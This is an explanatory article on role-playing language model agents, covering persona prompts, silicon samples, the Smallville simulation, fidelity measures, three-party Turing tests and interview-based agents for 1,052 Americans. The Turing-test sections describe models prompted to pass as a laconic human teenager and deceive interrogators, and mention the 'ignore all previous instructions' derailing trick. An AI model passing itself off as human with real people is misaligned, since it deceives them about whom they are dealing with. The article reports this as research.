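# Role-playing language model agents: how far a persona written in the prompt produces human-like behaviour

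## What a persona prompt is and how human-likeness is measured

A role-playing language model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes or acts as a particular person. The person can be a historical figure, a character from a novel, a typical member of some group or a living individual. Usually the model plays the part because the prompt, a passage at the start of its input, describes the person. That description is the persona, and persona conditioning means changing a model's behaviour by giving it one.

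*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a review of the field, lists emotional companions, video games, personal assistants and digital clones among the applications of role-playing agents. Social scientists and market researchers also want models to stand in for the people who would otherwise answer a survey, take part in an experiment or try out a website. This use is more demanding because the model has to respond as those people would have, whereas a companion app can succeed with a character who is pleasant and consistent. Whether a description in the prompt can achieve this is an open question, and studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

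### How a description changes the output

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns to do this in pre-training, when an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions fit a vast body of writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. For example, to continue an argument on a web forum plausibly, a system must have learned what the participants want and how they talk.

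A persona prompt changes the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words without changing its weights. The model computes P(next word | preceding text; θ), where θ stands for the weights and the persona is part of the preceding text. For example, given only "On my day off I like to", a model spreads its probabilities over sleeping, fishing, gaming and many other continuations. Adding a sentence in front about Joan Pruitt, an invented 52-year-old who drives a school bus in Dayton, Ohio, raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. Mentioning that she has bad knees lowers the probability of "hike" further. Deleting the persona restores the original probabilities.

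A one-sentence persona fits very many possible Joans. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part. In this account, the model holds a distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far, and each new line of dialogue narrows it. This is one reason to expect longer descriptions to help.

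Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, θ, by training it further, often on records of what people said or did. The model then behaves differently even with an empty prompt. Prompt-only methods steer the released model with text alone. The two are easy to combine because a fine-tuned model can still take a persona. When a study tries both, the difference in results gives some idea of what the prompt could not do.

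Nearly every model that people prompt today has already been through one extra round of training. Pre-training yields a base model, which simply continues text. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage harmful ones until the text predictor has become an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe this as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. (Some of this literature uses "persona" for the character itself and not for its description. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes.)

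If that picture is right, a post-trained model with Joan's description in its prompt is an Assistant doing an impression of Joan. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) propose this to explain what they found when they compared three base models and their post-trained versions with human answers to 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center. In one task, the models answered in free text as individual respondents, and the researchers added up the answers. The base models came closer to the human distribution in every comparison than the post-trained ones, which repeated themselves heavily. In the other task, the models estimated the percentages directly, and the post-trained versions generally did better. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that a model can correctly describe a 70–30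 split in one reply but fail to reproduce it over many separate replies. The impression-of-Joan account is still a conjecture, and Grief-Albert and colleagues concede that post-training may simply make output less varied, without any Assistant character playing Joan.

The broadest evidence on this comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to the participants' actual responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations.

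Binz and colleagues then put facts about each participant in front of the transcript: age, gender, nationality, education and, where they had them, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This hardly changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Many laboratory tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, have little to do with nationality, but the result also held when they kept only developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. By contrast, Centaur, a model already trained on human choices in psychology experiments, improved on its base model by 0.28 on tasks that were new to it. So training could capture something about human behaviour that these descriptions did not bring out.

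### Kinds of persona

Binz and colleagues supplied fairly little detail, and personas can hold far more. The least detailed personas in common use are a single line of demographics, such as "Joan is a 52-year-old white woman from Ohio, a bus driver with a high-school diploma who leans Republican." To the extent that such a line works, it does so because the model draws on what its training data associate with people of that description. *From Persona to Personalization* calls these associations statistical stereotypes.

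Joan could also write a paragraph about herself. She might leave out her political party but mention her two sons, the church choir and how much she hates being hurried. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected such paragraphs, along with much other data, from 1,052 Americans for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

A life story runs to several paragraphs and would tell how Joan's father lost his job at the plant and why she left her first husband. In the best-known version, *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues had a language model invent the stories from an open-ended prompt. They then asked the model demographic questions under each story to learn what sort of person it had produced, and selected a set of stories whose make-up matched the population they wanted. *Anamnesis*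 (2026) turns the procedure into an open-source platform. Because the stories aren't about real people, researchers can check the model's answers against those of a group but not against an individual's.

A persona built from past survey answers describes a real person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours. Joan's persona would then be a long list of questions and her replies, covering her personality, her reasoning, the risks she would take and the prices she would pay. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), that list came to about 128,000 characters per person. A simulation of one real person built from that person's own data is usually called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes any such twin as lossy by design, because no set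 of inputs captures a whole person.

An interview transcript is less orderly than a questionnaire but may include things nobody thought to ask about. In a two-hour interview, for example, Joan would wander off the subject and explain why she stopped trusting the school board.

Personality scores instead compress Joan into a few numbers, such as low extraversion and high conscientiousness on the Big Five, the standard set of traits in psychology. These scores are supposed to stay stable from day to day. Her emotional state is temporary. She might, for example, still be shaking because a truck has just cut across the front of her bus. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, argue that ordinary persona prompts fail to separate the two, because the model must infer Joan's lasting dispositions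 and her reading of the present situation in a single step. Their method first turns the profile into a fixed set of traits, then derives a new state for each situation (how aroused and how trusting she is), and finally asks for a decision.

Finally, a persona can grow while the simulation runs. If Joan quarrels with a parent at seven in the morning, her persona would include that quarrel by four in the afternoon.

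### Silicon samples and a simulated town

Current research goes back to two papers. One is *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that a language model could stand in for specific human sub-populations. Argyle and colleagues found that the biases of GPT-3, then a leading model, were fine-grained and followed demographic lines, whereas critics had tended to treat a model's bias as one uniform defect. A suitable description could therefore bring out the attitudes of a particular group. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". In one study, they withheld a single survey answer, gave GPT-3 the respondent's other answers as an interview, and had it supply the missing one. Its answers agreed fairly closely with the human data.

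*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations of that paper, repeats its procedure under many configurations, and finds that the results vary with the configuration. The configurations that most often outperformed a comparison between two halves of the human data were mostly those with little or no demographic information, even though demographic conditioning is the premise of the method.

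The other paper, *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), populated a small video-game town called Smallville with 25 characters run by a version of ChatGPT. Each character began with a one-paragraph description. The one for John Lin, who keeps the pharmacy, covers his work, his wife and son, and what he thinks of the neighbours. The software split this paragraph into his first memories and from then on recorded everything he did or noticed in a running list.

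Such a list soon outgrows a prompt, so at each step the software scored the memories for recency, importance and relevance, and passed only the highest-scoring ones to the model. The recency score was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent had last used the memory. Importance was the model's own rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), and relevance measured how closely the memory matched the current situation. Two or three times a game day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent events, such as that a student is devoted to his research, and stored them as further memories. It also made daily plans, since without them an agent would eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m.

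One agent started with the intention of giving a Valentine's Day party, and within two game days twelve others had heard about it and five turned up. For a stricter test, the researchers interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by believability, meaning how human an agent seems to the people judging it. Each judge saw answers from the full system, from three versions with parts removed, and from a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life and answered in character. On a scale similar to chess ratings, the full system scored 29.9, the crowdworkers 23.0, and the version with no access to memories 21.2.

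Beating the crowdworkers was a modest achievement, because they did not differ reliably from the version without memories and the researchers meant them only as a check of basic competence. The agents were also too formal and too agreeable, probably because of post-training. The party's host rarely turned down a suggestion and slowly took on other people's interests. This is an early case of persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from its assigned persona. John Lin is fictional, so his agent's answers cannot be compared with a real person's.

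### Believability, fidelity and the measures

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, distinguish believability, "how much people feel it is like a human", from accuracy, "how much it acts like a human". The broader term for accuracy is fidelity, which means how closely an agent's answers or actions match those of real people. Judges are enough to measure believability, but measuring fidelity requires data from the people being simulated. An agent can easily have one without the other. A simulation of Joan, a bus driver, might chat convincingly about her route but get her vote wrong, or it might predict all her survey answers without sounding like a bus driver.

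A simulation can match human answers at three levels. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use the term item-mean fidelity when the average simulated answer to each question matches the average human answer, and distributional fidelity when the spread and shape of the answers also match. Individual fidelity further requires each simulated person to differ from the average in the same way as the real person does. Shuffling the answers to a question among the simulated people would leave the average and distribution unchanged but destroy individual fidelity.

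The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that a simulation gets exactly right. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no. A simulator that predicts yes for everyone scores 60%, although its predictions carry no information about any individual and get the distribution badly wrong. Assigning 60 yeses and 40 noes at random would match the distribution exactly but lower the expected accuracy to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so a more realistic set of answers can score worse. On 150 core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Park, Zou and colleagues found that random guessing gets 35% right and always choosing the most common answer gets 59.3%.

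For answers on a scale, researchers often use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The result depends heavily on which numbers are compared. For example, suppose people rate their trust in doctors, television news and Congress from 0 to 10. The averages are 8, 5 and 2, and Joan answers 9, 4 and 3. A simulator that returns the averages for everybody has a correlation of 0.93 with Joan's answers across the three questions, even though it reflects only the general tendency to trust doctors more than Congress.

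The more telling test is to correlate predicted and actual answers across people, one question at a time. For example, it shows whether people the simulator rates as more trusting of Congress really do trust it more. The simulator that returns averages fails this test because it predicts the same answer for everyone, which leaves nothing to correlate. But a simulator that places everyone exactly three points too low still gets a perfect correlation, so careful studies also report the average size of the error.

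Ahn, Mao and Lee reviewed 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers. They found that 35 tested nothing beyond averages and 11 went no further than distributions. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of those six reported how accurate the plain average would have been as a prediction.

People sometimes misread questions, waver or change their minds, so part of the difference between one person's answers and the average is lasting and part is noise. A retest benchmark accounts for this by measuring how often people give the same answers when asked the same questions again. In the study by Park, Zou and colleagues, participants did so 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Simulators can be compared against this rate, but they can also exceed it. For example, a woman who answers yes nine times in ten, independently each time, will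 give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time, while a simulator that always predicts yes for her will be right 90% of the time.

Many studies divide a simulation's accuracy by the retest figure and report the result as normalised accuracy. This is reasonable because it avoids penalising a model for failing to predict noise, but it makes all predictions look better, including those that ignore the person. In the survey above, predicting each question's most common answer for all 1,052 people already reaches 75% of the retest figure.

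## The Turing test: a persona prompt that made judges choose the machine

The best-known test of believability is a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and then has to say which one is the person. If interrogators can't reliably do this, the machine passes.

Many researchers have used a simpler version of the Turing test, with one witness at a time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge had five minutes with a single witness. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, real people in 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. These verdicts depend partly on how willing a judge is to call anything human. Turing's version removes that problem because the judge compares two witnesses, knowing that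 exactly one is a machine. In that version, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen ran the three-party game with newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released as a preprint in 2025. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed wouldn't give it away. The median conversation was eight messages long.

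Every interrogator was scheduled to talk to GPT-4.5 with a persona, Llama-3.1-405B with the same persona, one of those two models without it, and a weaker baseline (ELIZA, or GPT-4o without a persona). The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human, so random guessing would give 50%. The 95% intervals below were calculated from the published counts.

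| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% of 107 games | 75.5% of 147 | 72.8% (67–78%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% of 108 | 64.7% of 139 | 56.3% (50–62%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4% of 53 | 47.1% of 70 | 38.2% (30–47%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% of 65 | 42.1% of 76 | 35.5% (28–44%) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% of 60 | 27.4% of 73 | 23.3% (17–31%) |
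| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% of 54 | 25.4% of 71 | 21.6% (15–30%) |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not reliably beat a chatbot from the 1960s. Both models clearly lost among the students when they had no persona, but among the Prolific workers their win rates of 42% and 47% were not significantly below chance. The students may have been harder to fool because they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch.

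### What the persona prompt contained

The character is a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is "always very chill", and doesn't know much about the world or pretend to. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full prompt, and much of the persona concerns typing. The model was told never to end a sentence with a period or put an apostrophe in a contraction. It was to keep most replies under five words, use some slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), though not in every other word, and ask questions back, but not every time.

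This persona is thin. The software added a name and a city, but the character has no family, job, politics or past. A reader would learn more about Joan Pruitt's place in society from her one line of demographics.

The researchers did not tell GPT-4.5 to misspell words or be bad at maths. Those instructions come from the 2024 prompt for GPT-4, which described a character who was "young and kind of sassy", typed too fast to spell well and was weak at maths. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes that prompt but attributes it to GPT-4.5. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains the models' success by saying that they made mistakes as a human would, but the only mistakes the later persona called for were missing punctuation and gaps in knowledge.

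In the prompt without a persona, the model was simply told that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts contained the rules of the game, notes on the interface, recent news and facts that participants would know, such as what the study paid. Because the software assigned witnesses at random and both prompts shared this background, the difference in win rates can be attributed to the persona text as a whole.

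Jones and Bergen did not test the typing rules without the teenager, or the teenager with ordinary punctuation, so their results don't show which part of the persona prompt made the difference. Most of the effect might come from the very short replies, which give a judge less to go on, or from the admitted ignorance. The background notes may matter too, but every language model had them. The gap between students and Prolific workers can't come from a different character. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), which reprints the prompts, notes that the persona given to the model for the student games differed only in the name of the recruitment system.

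Jones and Bergen also chose this persona because it had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The main experiment used fresh games, so the 73% is a fair estimate for this prompt with GPT-4.5, but an arbitrary persona would probably do worse. On Bergen's interpretation, as UC San Diego reports it, the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires, so the prompt would have supplied the missing knowledge.

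### What the judges noticed

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, poetry and arithmetic, but only 12% of games in the 2026 experiment included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators could cite only a gut feeling.

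Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, and those who did may have been better judges. Questions about human experiences worked poorly, perhaps because models are trained on so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Among the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. That is some reason to think the persona's limited knowledge mattered, because it hid a difference that interrogators could otherwise have used.

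These are still the judges' own accounts of their decisions, which can suggest that style matters but can't establish that it caused the verdicts. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual personalities, makes the same point about an earlier test.

A casual style can also make a witness seem like an AI. In the 2024 experiment, judges often gave an informal tone and spelling mistakes as reasons for thinking a witness was human. But when they decided that a GPT model or a real person was an AI, they most often said that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. The later character is more subdued than the sassy one, which may have helped, but the two experiments used different models and formats, so comparing their win rates can't show whether it did.

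Hager and colleagues kept 557 pairs of conversations from the 2026 experiment that were long enough to analyse. The original judges had correctly identified the human in 69% of the pairs where the model had no persona and 40% of those where it had one. The persona also lowered the accuracy of newer language models reading the same transcripts, from 96% to 59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93% to 58% for GPT-5.5. But GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is according to a language model, was right 89% of the time overall, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. The machine's text could therefore still be distinguished statistically, even where people had chosen it as the human's.

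### Longer games and a test in Finland

Jones and Bergen later ran a preregistered replication in which every game lasted 15 minutes instead of five. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5. It won 89 of 150 games, or 59% (95% interval 51–67%), which was only just significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

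The fall from 73% to 59% doesn't show that judges improve with time, because the model changed as well as the time allowed. Llama allows a cleaner comparison, since the same model with the same persona faced Prolific workers in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. The replication also had no condition without a persona, so it doesn't show whether the persona helps as much over 15 minutes as over five. It does show that two models with this persona could still pass as human after 15 minutes with judges who were looking for a machine.

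*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller test in Finnish. It preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance, because Finnish language and culture should be harder for a model to imitate. In 36 games, the final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This doesn't support the prediction, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy when they reached a decision could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

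### Why a machine can win more often than a person

Judges could pick the machine as the human 73% of the time because they could only compare each witness with their own ideas of how people chat and how an AI chats. A machine can fit a judge's idea of how people chat better than a real person does.

Suppose that Joan, the bus driver, is the human witness. Asked about her job, she types: "I've driven a school bus for twenty years. It's tiring, but I enjoy the children." The other witness types "nah no job rn just school". A judge who associates AI with polite, complete sentences will choose the second witness as the human. Some interrogators reasoned similarly about ELIZA, choosing it because it seemed sarcastic or because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

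The human witnesses also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Some people naturally seem more human than others in a chat, and a machine only has to be more convincing than most of the people it is compared with to win most of its games.

In fact, the high win rate is evidence against fidelity. If the machine were replaced by a second person drawn from the same pool, neither witness would have an advantage and each would win half the games on average. A machine whose conversations had exactly the same distribution as those of the human witnesses would therefore win 50%. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its conversations must have differed from theirs in some way that judges noticed and misread. Anyone who reversed all the judges' verdicts would have identified the machine in 73% of its games.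 (A rate of 50% would not prove a match either, because judges can overlook differences, as the success of GPTZero shows.)

The persona was also a poor description of the people it competed against. The Prolific workers had a mean age of 39, yet GPT-4.5 won more often among them than among students of about the character's age. The 147 conversations with versions of one laconic teenager would be a very poor sample of Prolific workers, with almost no spread of ages or interests. Each version could still win its game because the judge saw only one version at a time.

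Like John Lin of Smallville, the teenager is fictional, so there was no real person to match. *Identity from the Outside* likewise holds that short text chats with strangers show a generic human-likeness, and that a successful fictional persona is not a copy of anybody.

Judges who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from a particular person. Current methods failed with the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

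Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors by putting relevant messages from ten years of the author's private conversations into the prompt. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the author and the system about problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. They correctly identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, a friend impersonated the author, and the judges chose the system as the real author seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and 13 correct answers in 20 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 43% and 82%. Even a larger sample would show only whether the system sounds like the author to friends and colleagues in conversations like these, not whether it would make the same choices as the author.

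## Agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues tested whether agents answer as particular people would, and compared five kinds of persona for the same 1,052 Americans. They released a first version of the study in 2024 using GPT-4o agents, and have since rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5. The figures below come from the newer version unless stated otherwise.

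### The interviews and the five personas

In June and early July 2024, the survey firm Bovitz recruited American adults with quotas for age, gender, region, race, education and party. An AI interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

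The firm invited 1,458 people back, and the analysis covers the 1,052 who completed the second round. Prediction accuracy was about four points lower for the others, so including them would lower the accuracies reported below by roughly a point but hardly change the comparison between personas.

Park and colleagues took their interview script from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their lives, so that they could not tailor the questions to the test. The interviewer first asked for the participant's life story, then asked about family, neighbourhood, work, health, money, religion, race and politics. After each reply, a language model decided whether to follow up or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about favourite trails. The average participant answered 82 follow-up questions and spoke about 6,500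 words.

The researchers made five personas for each participant from this material. The demographic persona was five short sentences giving the person's political ideology, party, race, gender and age. The self-written persona was a paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. The third persona contained the person's survey answers, the fourth contained the interview transcript, and the fifth contained both.

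Claude Opus 5.5 received one persona and up to four questions at a time, with an instruction to answer exactly as that person would. The 2024 agents were more elaborate, with a memory system based on the one in Smallville and notes on each participant that GPT-4o had written in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. The notes did not affect the newer model's performance, so Park and colleagues dropped them.

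A test is meaningless if the persona already contains the answers. The researchers therefore removed from the survey persona any General Social Survey questions the model was about to answer and, for the Big Five, every item on the trait being tested. The interview needed a different check, because the interviewer might have asked a survey question in other words. A language model compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. They found that the interviewer had more or less asked 27 of the 177 survey questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. The researchers dropped those questions from the test, leaving 150. With all 177, the interview persona would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

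### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table gives the share of survey answers that each method got exactly right. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest | Distance covered from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
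| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic persona scored only about a point higher than giving everybody the most common answer. An interview or a set of survey answers scored nine points higher than the demographic persona, and the two together scored twelve points higher than it.

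This is a gain in how closely the model matches individuals. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran the model with no information about the person, which produced a generic respondent. With a demographic persona, the model's answers matched the generic respondent's 75% of the time and the participant's 61% of the time. With the combined persona, they matched the generic respondent's 64% of the time and the participant's 73% of the time. The combined persona also captured differences between people well. On questions with ordered answers, its predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest.

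The tie between interview and survey personas depends on whether the survey persona can include answers to related questions. For example, when the model predicted a participant's view of sex before marriage, the survey persona still included their view of sex between young teenagers. In an earlier test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions lowered the survey persona's accuracy from 64% to 60%. The interview persona scored 64% for the same participants.

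Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, on the personas and answers of some participants and tested it on others. With the combined persona, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it on demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%. Training therefore helped the model make better use of the information it was given about a person, but could hardly make up for a description that left most of that information out.

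The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the test questions. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method without a language model, had the same advantage and reached 72.6% using survey answers and demographics. They needed only about 200 people's answers to each question to match the interview persona. A researcher who can put a question to 200 people who have already taken the survey may therefore have little need for interviews with an AI. The prompted agents are more useful for questions that nobody has asked yet.

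### What "85% as accurate" means

The 2024 version became known for finding that agents built from interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, and papers still repeat the figure. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) states that agents matched survey responses "85% as accurately" as participants matched their own two weeks later, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives the figure as a share of test-retest consistency. Both descriptions are correct, but the number is easy to misread as the share of answers that the agents got right.

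It is a normalised accuracy, meaning accuracy divided by the retest figure. On the 150 questions that remain, the GPT-4o interview agents got 65.6% of answers right, which is about 83% of the retest figure. The combined persona with the newer model scores 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92%. (Park and colleagues calculate the ratio for each person and then average, which gives almost the same results.)

The score of 92% should be compared with the 75% that comes from giving everyone the most common answer. A better scale for individual fidelity would set the most common answer at 0% and the retest at 100%. The combined persona then scores (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, the interview persona 50% and the demographic persona 5%. The GPT-4o interview agents drop from 83% to 31%. GPT-4o with demographics got 56.2% of answers right, which puts it below zero. The most common answers here come from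 the participants themselves, so a researcher would not have them in advance. But the most common answers in the public 2022 survey do nearly as well, at 56.3% against 57.2% on the 132 questions where Park and colleagues could compare them.

Switching to the newer model raised accuracy by about four points on average. The gain was almost equal for the demographic and combined personas, so the gap between them stayed at about 12 points. At least for these two models, a detailed description was about as useful with the newer one as with the older one.

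Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed. The newer version of the paper reports raw accuracy next to the retest figures and moves the normalised figures to the appendix. This makes the results look less impressive but easier to judge.

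### Why a self-written paragraph added nothing

Surprisingly, agents given people's own descriptions of themselves did no better than agents given five demographic facts. One participant's paragraph mentions New York, a working middle-class family, sports, travel, new restaurants and kind friends. These details describe the participant much more fully than age and political party do, yet agents given paragraphs like this got 59.7% of answers right.

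The paragraphs and the demographics tied overall because two differences cancelled out. The paragraphs did better on questions about facts and behaviour, such as whether someone has a job (68% to 65%), but worse on political attitudes (59% to 62%). The demographic persona always included the person's ideology and party, which people often leave out when introducing themselves to a stranger. Joan Pruitt's paragraph about her sons and the church choir would help a model guess how often she goes to church, but it would give little idea of her views on gun permits unless she mentioned politics. About two-thirds of the 150 questions concerned political, social or moral attitudes.

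The paragraphs were also short. The median prompt had 679 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a paragraph and 686 with demographics, including the instructions and questions common to both, so the typical participant must have written about as much as the five demographic sentences. The comparison shows that at about the same length, personal details were no more useful than ideology and party on a survey largely about attitudes. It doesn't rule out that a richer description would help.

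Two other tests come closer to isolating the effect of richness. In the first, Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the questions and replies in each interview, leaving about 1,300 of the participant's words on average. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, still 6.7 points higher than with demographics alone. In the second, they added a different kind of information, the survey answers, to the full interview. This raised accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the 2.3 points gained from the other four-fifths of the interview.

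A 24-minute interview might not do as well. Random deletion leaves a few replies on most subjects, but an interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes would have heard the participant's life story and little about money, religion or politics. A short interview would need to cover many subjects quickly.

In the other test, the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary of its facts. This removed most of the participant's way of speaking but lowered accuracy only to 68.7%. The summary kept 91% of the interview's accuracy advantage over demographics, so the model was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it, which is desirable for a survey, though not for a Turing test.

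### Retrieval and inference

Park and colleagues propose that a transcript helps in two ways. In retrieval, the model finds an answer the participant gave while talking about something else. For example, someone asked about their health may say that they are too ill to work, which also answers a survey question about employment. In inference, the model combines a remark with general knowledge. A participant who had been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. A participant who is "very liberal or progressive" probably opposes the death penalty, though this is much less certain.

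To see how often each process was possible, they had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 transcripts for evidence on every survey question. Participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. The stated-or-implied share was 70% for facts and behaviour but about 25% for political, social and moral attitudes. Interviews also did best, relative to surveys, on the questions that participants had most often answered in passing. Interviews beat survey answers by 4.6 points on background and work, while survey answers did better on civil liberties, confidence in institutions, and gender and family.

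In a separate analysis of 59 agents, the researchers removed the questions whose answers were easiest to retrieve or infer from the interviews. This lowered the accuracy of the interview persona but not of the shorter ones, which is good evidence that both retrieval and inference matter. They don't explain the whole gain, though, because the interview persona still beat the demographic persona by five points on questions where participants had neither stated nor clearly implied an answer.

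Park and colleagues don't explain the rest. The model may combine many weak hints that would not count as evidence individually. For example, a woman who distrusts her landlord, her doctor and the local police may well distrust Congress too. The language model that produced the labels could also have missed some of the evidence the agents used.

The remaining process, whatever it is, seems to require a model that can read. When the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers representing its meaning and gave this to decision trees, the trees reached only 61.6%, no better than decision trees given five demographic facts.

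### Personality and economic games

For the Big Five, Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five trait scores with the five that the agent predicted, and measured the average error on a scale from 1 to 5. For the economic games, they converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error.

| Basis of the prediction | Big Five correlation | Big Five error | Error in games |
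|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average for everyone | – | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

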